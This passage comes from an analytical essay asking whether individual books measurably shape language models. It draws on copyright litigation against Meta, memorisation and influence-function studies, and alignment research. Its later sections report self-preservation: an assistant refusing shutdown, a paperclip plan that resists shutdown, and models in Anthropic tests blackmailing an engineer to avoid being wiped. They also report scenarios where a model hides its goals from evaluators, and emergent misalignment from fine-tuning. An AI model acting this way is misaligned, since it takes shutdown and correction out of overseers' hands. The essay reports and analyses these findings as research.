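This is 2,400 times smaller than 0.06%, so a test on one book would give the same result whether the library was worth 5% or nothing. Leaving out all eleven of our novelist's books would hardly help, since their combined effect would be 0.000275%, still more than 200 times too small to notice. If 200,000 books each added just under 0.06%, together they would raise the score by almost 12,000%. The 0.06% ceiling on one book's effect therefore doesn't rule out any plausible value for the library.

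These calculations are valid only if the books' effects add up. They may not if the books repeat much of the same material, and then we would learn nothing about the effect of the whole library from even a perfectly precise test on one book.

More runs would lower the ceiling, but slowly. Suppose the scores of models trained on the same text vary with a standard deviation σ, and the expert trains n models with the book and another n without it. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

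σ × √(2/n)

If σ is 0.06%, reducing the standard error to 0.000025% takes 2 × 2,400² models of each kind, or about 11.5 million. Even then, the standard error would be as large as the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom's method of fixing every random choice avoids the need for so many models, but its result applies only to one particular model.

None of this shows that the average book's effect is large. If Meta could measure it exactly and got 0.000025%, that would support an objector who means "small in proportion". The expert's result is evidence that one book doesn't noticeably improve a model's general abilities, and Vincent had predicted an average effect of nearly zero. But the expert's result doesn't show that a book contributed nothing, because the company could truthfully report the same result for every book in a library it badly needed. Vincent objects that the figure matters only if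 authors act one at a time.

### Testing a model on the book itself

Questions about the novel itself should reveal more of its effect than a general benchmark does. Asking the model to recite the book won't work, because a model may learn a good deal from a book it can't recite. Meta, for example, post-trained Llama to stop it reproducing certain text from its training data, and according to the District Court, neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the thirteen authors' books.

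In *Cloze Encounters*, Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj (2025) used a test called name cloze. They hid the name in a short passage that contained exactly one, and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the answer is Grover. The prompt doesn't mention the title, so restrictions on reproducing particular books are less likely to interfere. The researchers aimed to use 100 passages from each of 12,916 books, and scored each model by the percentage of names it got right. The test is hard enough that people score zero on similar passages, and none of the six models averaged more than 16%.

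About half of these books (6,349) were in Books3. Comparing the scores for books inside and outside the collection wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If Books3 contains more famous books, for example, a model could do better on them because people quote and discuss them widely online. Ideally the researchers would have chosen books at random and trained one large model with them and another without, but they couldn't afford to.

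They used publication dates instead. The person who compiled Books3 took the books from a pirate library whose coverage varied a lot from year to year. Nearly 14% of the collection dates from 2013 and 2014, and a book from 2018 is much more likely to be in it than one from 2022. If a book's publication year affects a model's recall of it only through its chance of being in Books3, the year works a little like a lottery for inclusion, and economists call such a variable an instrument.

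Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that Books3 includes 70% of the sampled books from well-covered years and 30% of those from other years, and that a model gets one more name per hundred right for the well-covered years. A difference of 40 percentage points in coverage has produced one extra name, so going from no coverage to full coverage should produce 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 extra names. In general,

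effect of inclusion = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in the proportion of books included

Jia and Nagaraj do this with a regression, which lets them use every year instead of two groups. They calculate the share of books in Books3 that came out in each year and use it to predict how likely each book in their sample is to be in the collection. They then estimate how a model's accuracy changes with that predicted likelihood. The share predicts inclusion well, and when it is one percentage point higher, a book from that year is 7.7 points more likely to be in Books3.

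The estimates for the six models were as follows:

| Model | Average accuracy | Extra names per hundred from inclusion | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so they can make small gains sound large. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 23% improvement means getting about three more names right in every hundred. The estimates for Claude and Gemini are only about twice their standard errors, so the evidence for those models is weaker. The smaller Llama model showed no effect while the larger one did, which suggests that a model needs a certain size to retain this kind of detail. All six models are old by now, and we can't tell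 from these results how much more a current model would retain.

The gain was larger for less popular books, which Jia and Nagaraj identified by their number of Goodreads reviews. Their explanation is that a famous book has substitutes in the training data, such as summaries and reviews, while an obscure one may have none. This counts against the assumption that only famous authors could have made a difference. If our novelist has few readers, a model may depend more on her own text for information about her characters.

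### Doubts about the estimates

For the most popular books, those with over a thousand reviews, inclusion in Books3 seemed to make recall worse. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling. It may be because the year of publication affects recall in some other way. Many famous books are old classics from years that Books3 covers thinly, and people have quoted them for decades. A model could recall them well without Books3, which would make recall look worse by comparison for the years Books3 covers well. Among obscure books the bias could run the other way, since people may have written more online about a minor novel from 2013 than about one from 1975. The researchers controlled for popularity and got similar overall results, but the number of Goodreads reviews is only a rough measure of how much text about a book was in a model's training data.

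The comparison also assumes that the models hadn't trained on the comparison books. Companies mostly don't disclose what they train on, so Jia and Nagaraj could only infer that a model had used Books3, except for Llama, where the use was already known. They took their test passages from Library Genesis, another pirate library. According to the District Court, Meta decided in spring 2023 to train on books from Library Genesis too. Llama 3.1 may therefore have trained on many of the comparison books. If it did, the true effect of including a book would be larger than the estimate.

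The study also doesn't measure exactly what would happen if a company removed one book and kept everything else. Books by the same author may well have entered Books3 together. If a character appears in all eleven of the novelist's books, a model trained without one of them might still supply his name. And the estimates are averages over thousands of books, so they don't show that any particular book affected the model.

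### Recall is not performance

Jia and Nagaraj claim that their results refute the idea that "any single source has a negligible effect on model performance". The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to the word "performance". He points out that earlier researchers had used the same test, filling in a hidden name, to find out which books ChatGPT had memorised, and that calling the result "performance" doesn't make it a measure of general ability. The task is almost the same as pretraining, so the score is unusually sensitive to whether the model has seen that exact text. Sag says it reveals "almost nothing" about whether the model can summarise a report or follow instructions. The statistical design doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect on name recall.

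Sag is right about this, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves describe the test as narrow. Their result doesn't contradict OpenAI, which was talking about a model's learning in general, or Meta's expert, who was talking about benchmarks. But Sag accepts that access to Books3 measurably affected what the models could recall, and for a claim based on contribution, that matters more than the argument over "performance". Anyone who objects that one book makes no detectable difference has to limit the objection to general benchmarks, because a book often does seem to make a difference on questions about the book itself.

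The two findings are compatible because a book can improve a model's answers about it without noticeably changing the model's score on a broad benchmark. A benchmark of 10,000 questions might include one that asks for a name from the novelist's fourth book. If training on that book raises the chance of a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points, as it did on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the expected benchmark score rises by 0.00028 points out of 100. That is about 1/200 of the change Meta's expert called noise.

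Neither finding is about the model's values. A model may be able to name the father in the novelist's fourth book regardless of what it advises about forgiving him, and two models with identical benchmark scores can give opposite advice.

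## Is influence spread across works or concentrated in a few?

The calculation with 200,000 books gave each book an equal share of the library's effect, but the real shares could be very unequal. If ten books supplied the whole 5% gain, each would add 0.5%, about eight times the change that Meta's expert called noise, and the average for the library would still be 0.000025%. A test of one randomly chosen book would almost certainly miss them. The objector needs premise 1 to be true of every author, so a tiny average isn't enough. We also need to know whether influence is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few works account for a disproportionate share of the total.

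### How uneven the scores are

Grosse and colleagues made the first large study of this in 2023. They scored training sequences for four language models, using queries that ranged from naming the first US president to writing code, solving mathematical problems and role-playing. Each score estimates how much one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of a whole answer. A score of s multiplies the probability of the answer by eˢ:

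| Score | Multiplies the probability by | Raises a 20% chance to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 20.02% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 54.4% |

Scores above 0.1 were rare. In the results the researchers plotted for eight queries on their largest model, no sequence scored above 1. Long answers are always improbable because the model could have chosen other words at every step, so an answer a few sentences long might have a log-probability of −50. A hundred extra sequences scoring 0.1 each would raise that only to −40. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to give these answers from a great many sequences, not from one or a handful.

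A single sequence can have more influence in a smaller model. For a query about the assistant's own design, the researchers print a sequence that scored 0.681 in the 810-million-parameter model, enough to nearly double the probability of the answer. The one they print for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, enough to raise the probability by about 13%. One pair of examples doesn't establish a trend, but it wouldn't be surprising if more texts influenced each answer in larger models, because those models connect texts by theme as well as by wording.

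The scores were also very unequal. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. So the average sequence in that group had 12 to 52 times an equal share.

Grosse and colleagues call this "a very crude measure" because it leaves out every sequence that made the answer less likely. They suspect it understates the concentration. Many of the small positive scores may be noise that equally small negative scores would cancel. Leaving out the negative scores keeps that noise in the total, which makes the top group's share look too small.

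They also looked at the 500 highest-scoring sequences from a scan of more than five million. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores better than the alternatives they tried. Under a power law, the proportion of sequences scoring above x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, so very high scores are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve.

We can't tell from the fit how concentrated the extreme end is, because the paper uses one convention for the exponent in its formula and another in its remarks on which distributions have an infinite standard deviation. For a query with a fitted exponent of 2.1, the top 1% of the tail would hold about 9% of the tail's total under the first convention and about 66% under the second. The 12% to 52% range doesn't depend on this fit, since the researchers got it by adding up scores directly.

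### Why both sides can cite these results

Someone defending the novelist can use this study to reject the argument from word counts. Her eleven books may be only one part in nine million of the text, but if some sequences have 52 times the influence they would have under an equal split, we can't infer her share of the influence from her share of the text.

An objector can accept this and reply that influence can be very unequal without any one text having much of it. In a scan of ten million sequences, the top 1% would be 100,000 sequences. Even if together they held 52% of the positive influence, each would hold on average about one part in 200,000.

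Nor is it much of a distinction for an author to be in the top 1%. A novel makes about 250 sequences. If high scores fell on sequences at random, the chance that at least one of them landed in the top 1% for a given question would be

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

In reality, high scores probably cluster in texts on related subjects, so fewer novels would have a sequence in the top group for any one question. But each question has its own top group, and over enough questions most novels would presumably have a sequence in at least one.

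The scans covered only a sample of the training data, which matters most for unusual questions. If only three texts in the data discuss a subject, a sample that includes one in every thousand texts will probably contain none of them. The top scores in the sample would then come from texts less closely related to the subject, and influence would look more evenly spread than it is. An objector therefore can't use low scores in a sample to show that no text in the full data had a high score.

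### Facts and methods

Influence can also be more or less concentrated depending on what people ask. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored the influence of five million pieces of pretraining text, each 512 tokens long, on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. They used the same kind of influence function as Grosse's team, but divided each score by the information content of the answer to compare long answers with short ones.

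The models mostly relied on different texts for each factual question. Whether a text had helped with the mountain question did little to predict whether it would help with a question about a library. For the mathematical questions, a text that helped a model find one slope tended to help it find others, even when the numbers were different. After the adjustment for length, each text usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

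The researchers then looked for the correct answer to each question in its 500 highest-scoring texts. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They attribute the drop on factual questions to the larger model's questions being more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The influential texts for the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in equations or computer code. For the larger model, eight such texts appeared a total of 51 times across the top-100 lists for the 20 slope questions.

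Whoever wrote one of those eight explanations has a small effect on each of a great many answers about slopes, so a test on a single question would understate that contribution. Our novelist may have contributed in both ways. Her character's name, like the height of the mountain, is useful for only a few questions. If her books taught the model a way of talking to someone about an estranged parent, that would be more like the method for slopes, and its effect could recur in conversations that never mention her. But the study covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, so applying it to novels is an analogy.

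In the larger model, the top texts held a bigger share of the positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, although each text had less influence in absolute terms. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, and it is the opposite of what you might expect, since a fact can come from one page while a method appears in many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see a fact several times to memorise it, and the answers to factual questions did often appear more than once among the top texts. They also warn that the result could be noise. For the mathematical question where influence was most concentrated, the top text was unrelated to the question.

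There is some evidence that the influence scores are meaningful. Removing high-scoring texts from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, then retraining it, reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number of texts at random. But this test used fine-tuning data, and the main results are about pretraining.

Matlin and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a 2024 study by Xinyi Wang and others, in which models seemed to rely on something like memorisation for knowledge and on more general patterns for reasoning. They also cite 2024 work by Tyler Chang and others on tracing facts to training texts. Some influential texts didn't state the fact in question, but taught the model what usually goes with a person, a thing or a type of relationship. When a model says a novelist was born in Dublin, for example, texts about other Irish novelists may have influenced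 the answer. So even a factual answer can have many contributors, and a text that states the fact isn't always the most influential.

### Some books leave far more behind than others

Memorisation tests allow a more direct comparison between books, because they don't require estimating how the model would have turned out without them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book.

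The software looks up the probability the model gives each correct token in turn and multiplies the 50 probabilities together, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A passage counts as memorised if the result reaches a chosen threshold. The book's score is the proportion of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised continuation. A threshold of 50% is very strict, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5).

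Here are the scores for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta:

| Model | Book | Memorised at the 1% threshold | Memorised at the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
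| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

At the strict threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 360 times as much of *Harry Potter* as of *Sandman Slim*, as a proportion of each book. Meta trained on both books, which were in Books3. The researchers started the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got it to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter*. Whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their software supplied the next chapter heading.

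Most of the models memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 at the researchers' loosest threshold (0.1%). But at the same threshold, it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The researchers checked that these weren't lucky guesses. They tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced only widely quoted passages, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. When they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

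A low score is harder to interpret, because a longer prompt can lead the model to reproduce more of a book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at the loosest threshold when given 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% when given 800-token prompts. A book could also change how a model writes or advises even if the model can't recite any of it.

### Fame and duplication

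The most likely reason a model memorises one novel and not another is duplication. Models memorise text more readily the more often they train on it, and a famous book is widely copied and quoted. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, from four companies, had memorised the same passages of *Beloved*. The passages contained well-known quotations, which the researchers confirmed appear many times online.

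Quotations from a book explain a model's memorising fragments of it better than its memorising much of the text. In Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, Mark Lemley, one of the researchers, pointed out that if the model had learned the book from quotations, it should reproduce a few popular passages and little else. The 42% figure comes from an earlier version of the study. Recall of nearly half the book suggests that the whole text was well represented in the training data.

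Understanding AI considers two ways that could have happened. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for Llama 1, so it may have run short of new text and trained on Books3 several times. Or it may have added fan forums, reviews and student reports that quote popular books. Repeating Books3 could explain why Llama 3.1 memorised more than Llama 1. The extra quotations could explain why it memorised more of Rowling's novel than Kadrey's, which repetition can't explain by itself because both books would have been repeated equally often. A reader of the article added that some fan fiction reproduces the original text word for word, with commentary between passages.

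Fame only partly explains which books a model memorises. Lemley said the model had memorised some popular books and not others, and that he couldn't find a clear reason. Memorisation also varies by developer. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* at the loosest threshold, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba managed about 4% and 6%. How much of a book stays in a model therefore depends partly on what the company did with the text, such as how often it repeated it and whether it removed duplicates.

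Leave-one-out can understate the influence of duplicated works. If a model has trained on a hundred copies of *Harry Potter*, removing one will change almost nothing, because the other 99 contain the same words. Every copy could have a leave-one-out effect near zero even though the model can recite the book. A model may retain less of an obscure novel that appears only once in its training data, but it could lose whatever it does retain if that copy were removed. This fits Jia and Nagaraj's finding that inclusion in Books3 improved recall more for less popular books.

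Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found something comparable in image classifiers in 2020. They trained many classifiers on random subsets of the same images to find the images that a classifier labelled correctly only when it had trained on them. These memorised images were often unusual examples of their class. Because they had few substitutes, some of them determined whether the classifier recognised a similar unusual image it had never seen. Similarly, if few other writers have described what our novelist describes, her books could matter more to the model than their sales suggest. Obscurity alone wouldn't give them that influence, since an obscure novel can also repeat what many other writers have written.

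So an objector must specify whether premise 1 is about a copy or a work. One copy of *Harry Potter* may well be negligible, but we can't infer much from that about Rowling's contribution. If a contribution-based claim rests on having written text that helped make the model, it seems natural to credit her with every copy of her words, whoever put it online. A fan's summary is a harder case, because the fan chose the words but Rowling invented the events. An attribution method can score the summary, but that score doesn't settle how to divide the credit between them.

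### From sequences to authors

The objection is about authors, but each influence score covers only a single stretch of text. Our novelist's eleven books make about 2,750 sequences. Suppose their average score for the question about the father is 0.0001, a thousandth of the level that Grosse's team rarely saw. If we simply add the scores, the total is 0.275, which multiplies the probability of the answer by 1.32. A 20% chance of "Yes, forgive him" becomes about 26%. If the average is 0.00001, the total is 0.0275 and the 20% becomes 20.6%.

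Both averages are invented, and either could occur even if scores above 0.1 are rare, so we can't use that result to determine whether this author's books noticeably affect the answer. We would have to score her sequences and include the negative scores. If half her reconciliation scenes make the advice more likely and half make it less likely, her total could be close to zero even though many of her sequences have an effect.

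Adding up the scores only approximates a group's influence, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. An influence function estimates the effect of a tiny change in a text's weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal. It also assumes that the answer changes linearly with the model's parameters. Under those two assumptions, the effect of removing a group always equals the sum of the effects of removing its members, but the actual effect of retraining without the group can differ from that sum.

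The sum of the scores can be too low, as it was for works A and B, which each scored zero although the company needed one of them. It can also be too high. Suppose the model can answer a question about a plot, worth 4 points, only if it has trained on both the chapter with the clue and the chapter with the solution. Removing either chapter lowers the model's result by 4 points, so the sum is 8, but removing both also lowers it by only 4. If a writer has returned to the same subjects for thirty years, her books probably overlap a lot, so adding up their scores would understate her effect.

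Measuring one book and multiplying by eleven would also be a mistake, because Cooper and colleagues found that memorisation varied between books by the same author. The models had memorised very little of most books by the authors suing Meta, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The results for his other books were different.

The safest comparison would be with a model retrained without any of an author's work, including copies and long quotations on other people's websites, but somebody would have to find all the copies first.

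We can reject the strongest version of premise 1 for some authors without the experiment. Llama 3.1 70B can continue *Harry Potter* word for word for pages, so Rowling's contribution to that model is large enough to detect. An objector could still say that her contribution is small relative to everything else, or that being able to recite a novel is different from having values the novel helped shape.

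## Do particular works shape a model's values?

To apply premise 1 to a say over a model's values, we need evidence about how the model chooses, advises and refuses. AI safety researchers have gathered most of it, mainly to learn how an assistant responds when somebody tries to switch it off, replace it or limit its power. We have to argue by analogy from those cases to advice about fathers.

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence scores for several answers of this kind. In one, a user tells an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. The training sequences that most influenced this answer in the largest model were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things and often want to survive. The top sequence features characters from Arthur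 C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In it, the computer Hal asks Dr Chandra why the crew can't stay, while Curnow keeps his hand near the cut-off switch.

A passage with a recognisable author ranked first for a question that bears on the assistant's values. But the top-ranked passage doesn't necessarily have a large share of the influence, and the other high-scoring texts had little in common with Clarke's. In the second sequence, a man dying of thirst in a desert watches a snake. A separate search, limited to texts that shared distinctive words with the query, ranked first a comic dialogue between a chronically ill person's brain, stomach and bowels. Neither text mentions AI. The researchers think the link between all three is a wish to carry on in the face of an ending. If they're right, a novel about people could affect what an assistant says about itself. Their explanation also suggests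 that many other texts could have a similar effect to any one of these.

The influence doesn't depend on shared wording, at least in large models. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the top English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's translated answers, but their influence grew with model size.

In another exchange, a user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposes defending its factory against attempts to shut it down and continuing until resources run out. Almost all the top sequences in the largest model were articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many discussed the paperclip scenario, a well-known thought experiment. Similar articles ranked highest when the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire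 resources.

The individual scores were small. The one passage the researchers print for the paperclip answer, ranked fourth, scored 0.075, which means one more copy of it would make that exact answer about 8% more likely. The one they print for the answer about goals scored 0.088, an increase of about 9%. For the query about the assistant's own design, which the researchers call "trade", the figure was 13%.

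Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating behaviour described in its training data, though not copying sentences. They call this only weak evidence against the idea that the model was making its own plans, because if it had learned to plan from many texts, no single text would have reached the top of the ranking. A ranking can also miss the sources of a disposition when many texts each contribute a little to it.

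### Training with and without writing about AI

An ablation gives more direct evidence, because researchers train models with and without some of the data and compare how they behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on roughly 550 billion tokens.

They trained the first version on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI, including hostile portrayals of characters such as Hal. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. For the third and fourth, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, written by other models, that made up about 1% of the total. In one version these documents were about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and in the other they were about AIs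 behaving badly.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against what the people responsible for the system want. They had synthetic documents written to match 2,671 of the scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They had none written for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

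| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The scores of 45% and 51% are therefore close to what we'd expect from a model with no preference, and 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. The drops to 31% and 9% are much too large to explain this way.

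The drop to 31% matters most for authors, because the text removed was ordinary web text that nobody had written to train a model. What people have written about AI does seem to affect how a model says an AI should act. But the blocklist removed an enormous amount of it. At 128,000 tokens per novel, 9.3% of the 500 billion tokens in the main stage equals about 360,000 novels. If the effect of 14 percentage points were shared equally, each novel's worth of text would account for

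14 ÷ 360,000 ≈ 0.00004 percentage points

The results have standard errors of one or two percentage points, so no test of this kind could detect the average novel's share. The real shares are probably unequal, as they were for other answers, but this experiment can't identify whose writing mattered. It shows that a genre affects a model's choices, which is possible even if no single work in the genre does.

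### Where the effect didn't carry over

The documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference in scenarios they didn't match, but those about well-behaved AIs did. The latter also lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but hardly changed its scores on the five broad personality traits that psychologists use, such as agreeableness and extraversion. The researchers suspect that the effect on general personality is fairly narrow. In a further test, this pretraining did not protect a model that later trained on harmful examples.

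Tice and colleagues also tested fiction, which would interest the novelist most. They tried adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories came to about 880 million tokens, or nearly 170,000 each, the length of a long novel. They also tried 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special marker. The targeted documents worked far better than either set of stories, which the researchers report as a negative result.

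They offer several explanations. Stories spend most of their words on plot, scenery and other characters. A model of this size may not be able to generalize from kindness in everyday situations to a decision about deceiving its developers. Or the targeted documents may have done well mainly because they resembled the test. Whichever is right, five thousand book-length works that all made the same point about AI had less effect than documents written to order. A novelist who isn't trying to make a point would presumably have even less effect on this test. But the test didn't cover anything she writes about, and the same stories might have changed the model's answers about friendship.

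The model's size and the cost of training also limit these results. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points. Their test also measured which action a model picks in a short written scenario, not what it would do with real tools and consequences.

### Text that a developer commissions

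Anthropic has blamed fiction for a specific failure in its own models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes used tactics such as blackmail to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model used evidence of an engineer's affair to try to stop him from wiping it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations of why Claude 4 did this. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have spilled over into it, or the safety training might have had gaps. They think the third explanation is largely right. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so in their view, when Claude was in an unfamiliar situation where it could use tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from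 science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a particular character, and that the model relied on expectations it had learned earlier when playing a different one. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

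Neither result shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could improve a model even if it had learned its bad habits from crime reports or office emails. To test the explanation properly, Anthropic would need to pretrain Claude without science fiction. Tice and colleagues did something similar with a small model, but their blocklist removed news, research papers and discussion of AI along with the fiction.

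The evidence that small, carefully made datasets change behaviour is stronger. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several of them and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
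| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. This dataset is the most striking because it contains no blackmail and no AI in danger. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Misbehaviour was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it, so the quality of the editing made more difference than the amount of text.

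Our novelist's eleven books come to about 1.4 million tokens, nearly half the size of the advice dataset, so an objector can't argue that they are too short to change a model's values. The advice had so much effect because of what was in it and how Anthropic used it. It was formatted as an assistant's conversations, it made the same kind of point over and over, and the model trained on it after pretraining. The novels were mixed in with trillions of other words, and nobody had edited them to fit a constitution. The advice shows that a developer can change a model's values with a small amount of text, but similar length is not enough reason to think an author's books have the same effect.

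Fiction worked better for Anthropic than it had for Tice and colleagues. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons and feelings in detail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. That may be why they worked, but Anthropic also used different models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done as well. They also warn that other companies may not get the same results with their own models.

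### When human writing isn't enough

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand pieces of subtly harmful medical or legal advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model learned an internal pattern for a villainous character during pretraining, and the harmful advice strengthens it. If so, we can ask which human writing produced the pattern, and whether that writing can make a model misbehave.

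In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on harmful advice, compared them with versions fine-tuned on good advice, and picked out the internal patterns that had become stronger. They then switched on individual patterns artificially. In the most extreme case, a well-behaved model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. They also ran a million web documents through the models to find which ones activated the patterns most. Many of these were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages that described villains, domination and abuse. Others covered unrelated subjects but shared a sarcastic tone.

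The researchers then fine-tuned models on up to a thousand of the best-matching documents, each paired with a question it might answer. Software cleaned up the web formatting but kept the content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, and in that run another 32% were incoherent. Next, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using the same documents only as a starting point. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 27B on a thousand of these produced up to 10.42% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent.

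The subject matter contributed. When the researchers made synthetic questions and answers from randomly chosen documents instead, the same model gave misaligned answers only 3.96% of the time. But the human writing didn't have a reliable effect until a machine rewrote it. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or something about the way models write made the difference.

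This tests a different stage of training, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation. A thousand documents in fine-tuning may do little even if hundreds of thousands in pretraining taught the model what a villain is like. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant, and that synthetic examples are an efficient way to specify that character. On that view, human authors supply the characters, and the developer's later training determines which one the assistant plays.

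A close match between an author's text and a pattern inside the model doesn't show that the text created the pattern or can make the model act on it. Vetter and colleagues say their matches are only correlations. They also didn't have the models' real training data, so they searched a public collection of similar web text instead.

It also makes credit harder to assign. Suppose the company had a model turn the novelist's scenes into conversations about estranged fathers, and used them in post-training. Her work might then affect the assistant's advice far more than her novels did in pretraining, even if the conversations contained none of her sentences. Removing her books from the pretraining data wouldn't remove that effect.

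### Unequal influence on behaviour

Even among texts of the same kind, some have much more effect on behaviour than others. In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated the influence of 5,900 examples of bad career advice on emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on all of them produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained:

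- Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.
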